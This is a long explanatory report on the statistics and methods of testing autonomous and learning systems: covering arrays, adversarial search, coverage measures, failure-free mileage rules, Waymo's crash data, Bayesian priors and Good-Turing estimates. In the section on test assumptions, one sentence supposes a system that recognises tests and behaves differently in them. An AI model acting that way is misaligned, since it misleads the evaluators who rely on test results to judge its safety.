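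The properties proved are narrow. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, letting each number move by up to two levels out of 256 in either direction allows about 10^2,147 images. A single proof can cover them all, which no programme of tests could do. But they all look like the same photograph, and the robot's next view of the street will almost certainly not be among them. In the indoor recognition problem, the permitted camera movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody has a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian", so a prover cannot check whether the robot always sees one.

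No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases. Eight of the thirteen tools also gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the competition's main track. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished tool gave 955. A tester who relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the tool behind it is reliable.

### Grouping cases that should behave alike

Testers of ordinary software often divide inputs into equivalence classes, which are sets that the program should treat alike. If the robot's controller rejects any parcel over 5 kilograms, one light parcel can stand for all the permitted weights. Boundary tests then check weights just below, at and just above 5 kilograms, where a programmer may have written the comparison wrongly. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) recommends both techniques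 for bought-in software whose code the testers cannot see. Both techniques work less well for a learned pedestrian detector, because nobody chose its boundaries or knows where they lie.

Covering arrays group combinations of conditions. An array of strength two is a list of tests that includes every pair of values for every two factors. The ten yes/no conditions on the robot's street have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover all the pairs:

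| Test | Conditions present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Rain, darkness, ice, pedestrian, dog, bicycle |
| 3 | Rain, darkness, ice, obstacle, low battery, lost signal |
| 4 | Rain, pedestrian, dog, obstacle, low battery, dirty lens |
| 5 | Darkness, pedestrian, bicycle, obstacle, lost signal, dirty lens |
| 6 | Ice, dog, bicycle, low battery, lost signal, dirty lens |

Testers can choose a set of tests that covers every combination of any two conditions. For rain and darkness, at least one test has both, one has neither, one has rain without darkness and one has darkness without rain. Lanus and colleagues note that the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions. Forty yes/no conditions therefore need nine tests, whereas testing every combination of all forty would take 1.1 trillion.

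The tests are guaranteed to trigger any failure that depends on no more than two of the listed factors, provided that the failure occurs every time those values occur together. If the robot fails only in rain and darkness with a dirty lens, the six tests miss the failure because none of them includes all three conditions. Testers can cover every combination of three factors with more tests, but they must still know the factors in advance and divide continuous ones, such as distance, into levels. If they don't list timing as a factor, the tests may miss failures that depend on when the camera view changes.

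The choice of factors also determines what "every pair" means. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about images, gives an example. If testers treat each altered image and each altered question as a single value, covering all pairs requires testing every altered image with every altered question. If they instead treat each alteration's type and severity as separate factors, they can claim pairwise coverage with fewer tests.

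*TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. Good evidence supports this assumption for ordinary software. In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failure records from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and other programs. Most of the failures required only one or two factors, and none required more than six. This fits how people write programs, since a faulty line typically runs only when a few explicit conditions are true.

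Learned perception may not follow this pattern, because a network adds up many small influences. Suppose the robot's confidence about where the kerb lies starts at 1, each of the ten conditions lowers it by 0.08, and the robot leaves the pavement when it falls below 0.5. Six conditions lower the confidence to 0.52 and seven lower it to 0.44. No test in the table has more than six conditions, so the robot passes them all. But it would fail in 176 of the 1,024 combinations, or 17 per cent. Six combinations chosen at random would have a 68 per cent chance of including a failure.

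Real networks may behave better or worse than this invented one. TestifAI reports that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aimed to produce varied test inputs and did not model how alterations interact. The figures for ordinary software therefore give little reason to trust a short list of tests on a camera system.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also use the result of each test to choose the next. Corso and colleagues describe this as a contest in a simulator between the system and an adversary, which controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor errors. The tester chooses a measure of how close each run came to failure, often the smallest distance between the robot and a person. An optimisation program tries many disturbances, keeps those that brought the system closest to failure, varies them and repeats. If the closest approach shrinks from 2 metres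 to 1 metre and then to 20 centimetres, the program is approaching a collision that random trials might take years to produce.

Reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, can instead teach the simulated pedestrian how to respond to the robot at each step. In a version called adaptive stress testing, the pedestrian's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a collision that needs two independent 1-in-10 events scores better than one that needs a single 1-in-1,000 event. Training therefore moves the pedestrian towards the most likely failure, which is usually more useful to an engineer than an unlikely one.

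A search covers only what the simulator can vary. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most current methods test one autonomous vehicle at a time. A few tools put several in the same simulated traffic to look for collisions that single-vehicle tests miss.

The number of failures found also depends on the search tool. One set of 60 problems in the 2026 prover competition contained counterexamples that its designers had hidden from standard search methods. The best tool found 45 of them, others found 39, 14, 13 or 7, and two found none. How much reassurance a search gives when it finds no faults therefore depends on how well the tool has found known faults.

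Finding failures is a separate task from estimating how often they occur. If a steered search produces 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, the robot does not have a collision rate of 5 per cent, because the search made dangerous situations far more common than they are on the street. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the real probability of a situation x and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The estimated failure rate over N simulated runs is

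(1/N) × the sum, over the runs that failed, of p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a child runs in front of the robot once in 10,000 deliveries, and the robot hits the child in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is one collision in 100,000 deliveries, so ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce ten collisions. If the tester instead makes a child run out in half the runs, about 200 runs produce ten collisions, a five-thousandth as many runs. Each collision then counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000 of a collision. The estimate is 10/200 × 1/5,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

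Engineers at the University of Michigan reported in 2023 that training the surrounding traffic to challenge a driverless car let them evaluate it 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The estimate is accurate only if p(x) is. If children actually run out once in 1,000 deliveries, the estimate is ten times too low, however many runs the tester adds. It also omits any failure that the simulator never produces. Corso and colleagues see a use for both tasks, because developers need examples of failures to repair the system and regulators need the probability of failure to decide whether to accept it.

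### What coverage figures count

When a search finds nothing, testers often cite coverage to show that they looked widely enough. For neural networks, the usual measures count how many neurons, or combinations of neurons, a set of tests has activated. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a tool called DeepCT keeps a table of neuron combinations and generates new inputs to cover those not yet tested, which can take a lot of computing for large models. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, so trying to cover combinations of neurons also leads to state-space explosion.

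Higher neuron coverage does not reliably mean more faults found. M$^3$-Test cites an evaluation showing this, and therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. This comparison is sounder when a larger set of tests has already revealed many failures. It is less useful for a new system, because testers do not know how many failures there are to find.

For driving, *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts simulated scenarios by six features: operating domain, interaction between road users, level of risk, behaviour, type of failure, and whether the scenario is valid evidence. Each feature has a list of categories. The measure combines the share of single categories that the tests have reached with the share of pairs:

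coverage = α × (average share of categories) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs)

The tester sets α, the weight given to covering single categories rather than pairs, between 0 and 1. Suppose each of six features has five categories. Five well-chosen scenarios can include every category, but they cover only five of the 25 pairs for any two features, or 20 per cent, and only five of the 15,625 combinations of all six. Their coverage score is 60 per cent with α at 0.5 and 92 per cent with α at 0.9. Testers should therefore fix the categories and α before they see the results.

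### The dispute over designed experiments

A covering array shows whether a failure occurs, while a designed experiment varies several factors at once in a planned pattern to estimate how much each one changes the result. For the robot that loses confidence about the kerb, one standard plan of twelve runs could measure the effect of each of the ten conditions. No run combines more than six conditions, so the robot would stay on the pavement throughout. If the tester recorded the robot's confidence in each run, they would find that each condition lowers it by 0.08, and so that seven together would cause a failure.

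That prediction depends on the effects adding up. A plan might test three factors in four runs: a dirty lens only, rain only, darkness only, and all three together. If the camera fails only when it is both raining and dark, the tester sees one failure, in the last run, and the arithmetic assigns the same effect to all three factors, including the lens, which did not contribute. Statisticians call this aliasing. Lanus and colleagues explain that planners accept it when they expect the interactions between factors to be insignificant.

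In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues saw no basis for that expectation in complex autonomous systems, so they denied that designed experiments could guarantee coverage. They had more hope for efficient searches for problem areas but warned that search might not be enough either. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook nevertheless presents designed experiments as a way to explore an autonomous system's "vast operational space" with fewer resources. It includes them in a wider set of scientific test techniques that the department's regulations require.

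The two documents hardly disagree about whether success can be guaranteed. The guidebook acknowledges that learned components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs, and that adequate coverage is harder when performance is sensitive to small changes. It also does not claim that its methods are sufficient to guarantee success. Its pages on simulation are less careful. They promise comprehensive testing of all operational conditions and edge cases, even though the guidebook itself counts billions to trillions of combinations.

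Testers can use a designed experiment to learn efficiently whether darkness matters more than rain, especially for parts of the system that respond gradually. But a good result does little to rule out an isolated failure between the tested points, which is the kind Sparrow and colleagues had in mind.

The guidebook recommends testing in rounds. Testers first run large batches of fast simulations to find where performance starts to degrade, then spend their few realistic trials there. If the trials disagree with the simulations, they correct the simulator and repeat the batch. The guidebook advises against running trials in conditions where the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily. Skipping these trials saves money, but it is risky for any system that can fail an easy case after passing a hard one. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested could fail this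 way.

Li and colleagues object more broadly to how researchers justify tests of driverless cars. Because ordinary driving on public roads rarely produces complex incidents, many test methods create extreme situations, often with no check that any driver could survive them. A delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second and can slow by at most 2 metres a second every second needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 0.56 metres, to stop. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 30 centimetres ahead, every possible controller hits them. A search program that minimises the distance between robot and pedestrian will collect such collisions, even though they are not evidence about the quality of the software. Li and colleagues call this false rejection.

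The opposite error, false acceptance, occurs when a test is so easy that a reckless car also passes. The researchers conclude that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots. They place most of the responsibility on developers, who should design autopilots so that passing a hard case implies passing an easier one. Testing would then be much simpler, because a few cases near the limit of an autopilot's abilities could represent the rest.

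### Narrowing the operating domain

The simplest way to shrink the space is to let the system do less. If the maker of the delivery robot rules out rain, darkness and ice, seven yes/no conditions remain and the number of combinations drops from 1,024 to 128. But if 30 per cent of orders arrive after dark, 20 per cent in rain and 5 per cent in icy weather, independently of one another, the robot can make only 53 per cent of the deliveries (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95).

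Some restrictions reduce the robot's usefulness far less. Staff could clean the lens and charge the battery before each trip, which takes a few minutes. This removes two conditions and cuts the number of combinations from 1,024 to 256. A maker who wants to save on testing should look first for conditions like these, which multiply the number of cases but add little to the robot's usefulness.

A restriction removes a condition from the tests only if something keeps the robot from encountering that condition. Staff can keep the robot indoors at night, but rain may start halfway through a delivery. The maker then has to show that the robot detects the rain and stops somewhere safe, whichever permitted combination of conditions it is in when the rain starts. This is easier than delivering parcels in the rain, but it still needs testing. A learning robot also keeps changing within a smaller domain,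 since even one that works only on dry days stores new facts about each site it visits.

Sparrow and colleagues thought that testing methods might keep pace with projects that add only a little autonomy to existing machines, as anti-lock brakes do, and where few factors matter. A military vehicle is harder to restrict to certain conditions, because an enemy who learns that it works only in dry weather can wait for rain.

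## How much failure-free testing does a reliability claim need?

However far the maker of the delivery robot narrows its operating domain, someone must still decide how many failure-free journeys would justify a claim such as that it fails "less than once in 100,000 kilometres". For a frozen system whose tests resemble its actual use, statistics can be used to calculate this number, which depends on the claimed failure rate and not on the number of possible states.

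### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose the robot fails on each delivery with probability p, and the outcome of one delivery does not affect the next. The probability that it completes n deliveries without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The testers want n to be so large that a robot with an unacceptable p would rarely get through. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of passing such a robot, they need (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is −2.996 and, when p is small, the denominator is almost exactly −p, so

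n ≈ 3/p

A claim of less than one failure in a million deliveries needs about 3 million failure-free deliveries for 95 per cent confidence. At 20 deliveries a day, one robot would take 410 years and a hundred robots about four. For 99 per cent confidence, the number of deliveries rises to about 4.6 million. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples, 3 and 4.6, for industrial safety software, where the strictest targets limit failures per hour. A limit of one failure in 100 million hours needs 300 million failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence.

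If the robot fails once during the test, the testers need a longer run. They now ask how often an unacceptable robot would fail no more than once, which is approximately

e^(−np) × (1 + np)

This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 4.7, so the one-in-a-million claim needs 4.7 million deliveries if there is one failure and 6.3 million if there are two. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, applied the same formula to American road deaths, which then occurred about once every 85 million miles. To show that a driverless car does at least as well, its maker would need 255 million miles without a death, 403 million with one or 535 million with two.

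"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate worse than the one claimed would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because if a manufacturer submits only bad robots, every robot that passes is bad.

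The rule also rejects many robots that meet the claim. A robot that fails half as often as the claim allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 per cent chance. To be likely to pass at the first attempt, a robot has to be far more reliable than the claim requires.

Exposing a bad system takes much less testing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They measured about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Confirming that a car matches human drivers on this measure would take about a million crash-free miles, but a car that crashes as often as this one has a 95 per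 cent chance of crashing within the first 1,000.

### Targets too low to test

Aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have to meet much stricter targets. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated how long testers would wait to see just one:

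| Copies tested at once | Average wait for one failure | Clean run for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

*Average waits from Butler and Finelli; the last column applies the 3/p rule to the same target.*

Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows testers to run more than ten copies.

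They also examined whether developers could record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend instead of testing the final program. In data from an earlier experiment, the failure probability of a program called A1 fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 over six stages of repair. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the probabilities implies that each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

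If the software reads ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. The trend line reaches that probability after 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, so testers would wait about 340,000 years on average to see it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the observed range.

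Systems that act rarely are an exception, because testers can present inputs one after another instead of waiting for them to occur. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. The robot's emergency stop might qualify if it starts from the same condition each time, but its steering software would not, because it responds to a continuous stream of inputs.

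Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean run says about the future. Suppose that an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability of another t clean hours is

t0 ÷ (t0 + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To claim that the chance of failure in the next ten hours is one in a billion, the assessor would need about 10 billion failure-free hours, the same number as in Butler and Finelli's calculation. An assessor who claims that level of reliability after a short test must have believed in it almost as strongly before the test.

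Simulation has since become fast enough to run billions of test miles, but the number of miles required has not changed. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues. But simulated miles count towards 3/p only if failures are as frequent in the simulator as on the road. This is hard to check for a failure that occurs once in a billion miles, because testers have almost no real cases to compare.

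### What driverless mileage can support

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. The figure became a standard argument that test driving could not establish the safety of driverless cars.

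RAND estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. A count of 43 commonly varies by six or seven through chance alone, so over a shorter distance the difference between the car and human drivers would be hard to tell from luck.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's taxis as an example. The city's 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had one crash involving death or serious injury per 134 million miles. Driverless cabs would need to travel 401 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their crash rate was no higher. A driverless fleet of the same size could cover that distance in about five months, but the city would have to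 put every cab into service before it knew whether they were safe.

Waymo has since accumulated mileage on this scale by expanding a commercial service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match humans |
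|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | not given separately | 275 million |

*The first three rows use Waymo's figures, which count vehicles involved in crashes. The last uses RAND's national rate of deaths. The final column applies the 3/p rule with 95 per cent confidence.*

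The mileage is more than enough for the first three outcomes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death, but they were in about three. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would produce eight such crashes over that distance, that rate would still be 86 per cent below the human one.

The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion would still hold.

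Other researchers have found large reductions with different definitions of a crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this measure, Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers and had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and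 90 per cent.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. At the human crash rate, a fleet would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15 per cent of the time. In Los Angeles, where the cars had driven 67 million miles, human drivers would have had about ten, so a count of zero is strong evidence. IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above the human rate in Austin, also from a small sample.

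Reliability is even harder to demonstrate for deaths. The 271.3 million miles almost equal RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. RAND's figure is also based on a national average that includes freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

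Koopman, Kane and Black point out that inferring fewer deaths from the fall in injuries assumes driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. Waymo's figures show a different mix. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, so rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes the general point that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls by more than the total rate. The ratio of deaths to injuries might have fallen too, since intersection crashes can be severe, but we can't tell from the injury count.

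Mileage also provides little evidence about individual versions, because Waymo pools its software releases. If one release drove 10 million miles at the human crash rate, it would have about 38 injury crashes, so a count near Waymo's average of seven would show a clear improvement. But it would have only about two serious ones, so having none would be weak evidence of improvement. An operator can therefore assess how often each release causes common harms, but may replace it before learning much about rare ones.

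The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data do not show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive driver. The data also do not cover snow, which is rare in these cities, or other companies' fleets. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those fleets because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

### Using evidence from the design

The 3/p rule does not depend on how engineers built the system. A robot with a separate, fully tested emergency brake needs as many failure-free deliveries as one without. Bayesian methods let an assessor include evidence about the design. Before the test, the assessor states how plausible each failure rate is. This is the "prior" distribution, which the assessor then updates according to how well each rate predicts the test results.

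Zhao, Salako and colleagues show how this could work for driverless cars. Suppose the designers aimed for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p. Design reviews, simulation and checks on the car's simpler safety systems give the assessor confidence θ that they succeeded. The method also needs a lower limit on the death rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every tyre failure. The assessor assumes nothing more about how likely each rate is.

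Many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. When testing produces no failures, that prior places every successful design exactly at ε and every unsuccessful one just above p. An unsuccessful car is then only slightly worse than human drivers, which makes it as hard as possible to detect by testing.

The odds that the design succeeded start at θ to 1 − θ. For 95 per cent confidence, they must reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile slightly favours the better car, and n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^((p − ε)n), so the number required is

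n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (p − ε)

With 90 per cent prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to double, roughly. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10 per cent, they have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. The formula gives these requirements:

| Confidence in the design before the test | Clean miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|
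| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the approach. Raising the assessor's starting confidence, θ, from 90 to 95 per cent cuts the required road testing from 69 million miles to zero. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults. Nuclear engineers may have such a record for simple protection software. Makers of learned driving software have much less evidence of this kind, so they would have to base most of their case for a high θ on simpler parts, such as a monitor that stops the car.

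The conservative method limits the harm that an optimistic prior can do. A failure-free run of any length can't support a claim better than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. As the claim approaches ε, the denominator in the formula approaches zero and the required mileage rises steeply. An assessor who chose a smooth prior for mathematical convenience might get a stronger result from the same data, but part of that result would come from the shape of the prior.

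A confident prior also helps less once failures occur. In one example, Zhao, Salako and colleagues assume 43 deaths and ask how many miles would show that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The classical answer is 5 billion, whereas the conservative method with 90 per cent prior confidence requires 79 billion. That prior confidence applied only to the car being 100 times safer than human drivers, and 43 deaths in 5 billion miles are strong evidence that it is not.

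"Conservative" also has more than one meaning. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic.

### When the calculation applies

All these numbers depend on the assumptions that the tests represent later use, that their outcomes are independent, and that testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret these assumptions strictly. They discuss a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours with an operating system and wants to use that record to approve it for a new safety task. That is more than enough hours, but they reject the argument because the new task would have to supply the same inputs, in the same proportions, as the earlier use.

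They illustrate the danger with software that has a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The operating records look perfect because this combination never occurs in them. If the new application sometimes produces it, the software will fail each time, even if all the other inputs match the records exactly.

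The delivery robot could have the same problem after dark. Suppose it hits a pedestrian once in a million kilometres by day and once in 20,000 at night. If the testers drive it 300,000 kilometres by day, there is a 74 per cent chance that it hits no one, in which case they can claim a rate below one collision in 100,000 kilometres. If customers' orders then put 30 per cent of its driving at night, the true rate is one collision in 64,000 kilometres.

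Repeated trials in similar conditions can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If testers send the robot along the same street ten times in an afternoon, the runs may all succeed or fail together. If every group of ten runs did so, 3,000 deliveries would contain only 300 independent trials, and a failure-free record would support a limit of one failure in 100 instead of one in 1,000. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown, so the assessor needs evidence about that chance as well as about the failure rate.

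The number of trials needed rises in inverse proportion to the share of failures that testers notice. If they notice only half of the robot's failures, a failure-free record bounds only the rate of failures they would notice, so they need 6/p trials instead of 3/p. If a system recognised tests and behaved differently in them, its test results would not show how reliable it is in use.

Testers can also invalidate the calculation by letting the results decide when they stop. Suppose they plan for 3/p clean trials, extend the run to 4.7/p if they see one failure, and extend it again to 6.3/p if they see two. Each threshold is correct for a test fixed at that length, but the robot gets three chances to pass. A robot that fails at exactly the unacceptable rate p will pass 9.4 per cent of the time instead of 5. If the testers discard the record after every failure and start again, the robot will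 eventually pass.

Waymo avoids part of this problem by publishing its benchmarks in advance and running a comparison only when earlier calculations indicate that it has enough miles. The Bayesian calculation does not depend on why the testers stopped, if they count every trial. It does not correct the error they introduce by leaving out the failures before a repair and assuming that the repair worked.

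Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept independent miles with a constant failure rate more readily than Ladkin and Littlewood do, considering them a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. These assumptions need to be more accurate when the margin is smaller. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is so large that modest errors in the assumptions would not reverse it, but such errors could invalidate a claim that only just reaches 3/p.

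### Which assumptions learning breaks

Learning in operation breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate most directly. If p1 is the robot's chance of failure on its first delivery, p2 on its second and so on, the probability of a clean run is approximately

e^−(p1 + p2 + ... + pn)

A test without failures therefore bounds the average failure rate during the test. After 3,000 deliveries without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the average was below one in 1,000. If the rate rose steadily from zero, it could have reached one in 500 by the end. The test also sets no limit on the rate after it ends. If learning made the robot safer throughout, the average would overstate its current failure rate, but the testers cannot tell from a record with no failures whether the rate rose or fell.

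Butler and Finelli anticipated the difficulty in a footnote, although they were not writing about learning. If a system's failure probability changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each time of interest, after putting the system into a state it might be in at that time. Testing the robot as it would be after one day, one month and one year would take three sets of 3/p trials, and the testers would have to produce suitably experienced robots for each set. Butler and Finelli thought this was unrealistic, since even a constant failure rate was impractical to estimate.

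The trials aren't independent either, because the robot carries what it learned on one delivery into the next. They also stop being representative if the robot learns to avoid situations it may later have to face, like the vehicle that avoids brown ground.

Testers can restore the assumptions by freezing a copy of the system and resetting its memory before each trial, but the result then applies only to that version. For software with memory, Ladkin and Littlewood suggest instead treating everything between one reset and the next as a single trial. For the robot, a trial could be a month of learning from the released version. To show that fewer than one month in 1,000 contains a collision, the maker would need 3,000 robot-months without one, or 250 robots working for a year with a reset every month. This claim would cover learning, but only for the first month after a reset. The months must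 also be representative and independent, so 250 robots in one town might not be enough.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs less testing, in which a safety system that does not learn determines most of the overall failure rate. If a fixed controller reliably stops the robot whenever someone steps in front of it, the collision rate may stay roughly constant while the navigation software changes. They call this a first approximation, because the learned part may start to make mistakes that the fixed part was not designed to catch. For example, if a robot learns to travel closer to walls, its emergency brake could have too little time to stop it when someone comes out of a doorway.

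## When is further testing no longer worth its cost?

Few teams can afford to run as many tests as the 3/p rule requires for a very rare failure, so they often ask whether another week of testing will find enough problems to justify its cost. To answer, they need to estimate what problems remain undiscovered and how much it would cost to leave them unfixed.

### The chance of seeing something new

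Suppose the testers of the delivery robot run 10,000 trial deliveries and sort what the robot does into kinds of behaviour, such as waiting for a pedestrian or reversing out of a blocked alley. They see most kinds many times, but 12 kinds exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after two wartime codebreakers, gives the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour not seen before:

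kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests = 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12%

We can see why by shuffling the 10,000 deliveries and looking at the last one. Its behaviour is absent from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 12 that occurred once. The chance of that is 12 in 10,000, and delivery 10,001 should have nearly the same chance of showing a new behaviour.

Ecologists use the same estimate for undiscovered species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on an image-reading library found in many web browsers and counted each distinct path through the code as a species.

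| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Testers shouldn't rely on the time since the last discovery. In the fifth row, it fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds even as the search became about ten times less productive.

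A crash would also count as a new species, so if none has occurred, the discovery probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme offers this as a partial answer to Dijkstra, because it means testing can show, with a stated likelihood, that bugs are absent.

A related formula estimates how many species remain undiscovered. It squares the number of species seen exactly once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and had seen 70 of them exactly twice, so the formula gave about 1,430 undiscovered paths and a coverage of 78 per cent. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. Measured against that total, coverage at 12 hours was about 91 per cent, so the earlier estimate was too low. The 24-hour estimate of 98 per cent was too high, since the later total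 implies about 94 per cent. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking how reliable such estimates are.

The discovery probability also depends on how testers define a kind of behaviour. If they record every halt as "stops for an obstacle", fewer kinds will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though the robot hasn't changed. The estimate applies only to inputs like those in the tests, so 10,000 daylight deliveries give no estimate for the night. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, but the true probability may be higher. By the 3/p rule, 10,000 tests without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of 0.03 per cent.

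Guided searches cause a further problem because they don't sample at random. AFL, for example, keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them further. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work showing that existing estimates for such fuzzers significantly understate the risk of undiscovered bugs. Guided searches can also start making discoveries quickly again after a slow period. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method forecast that statement coverage would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 per cent.

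### Why each further bug costs more

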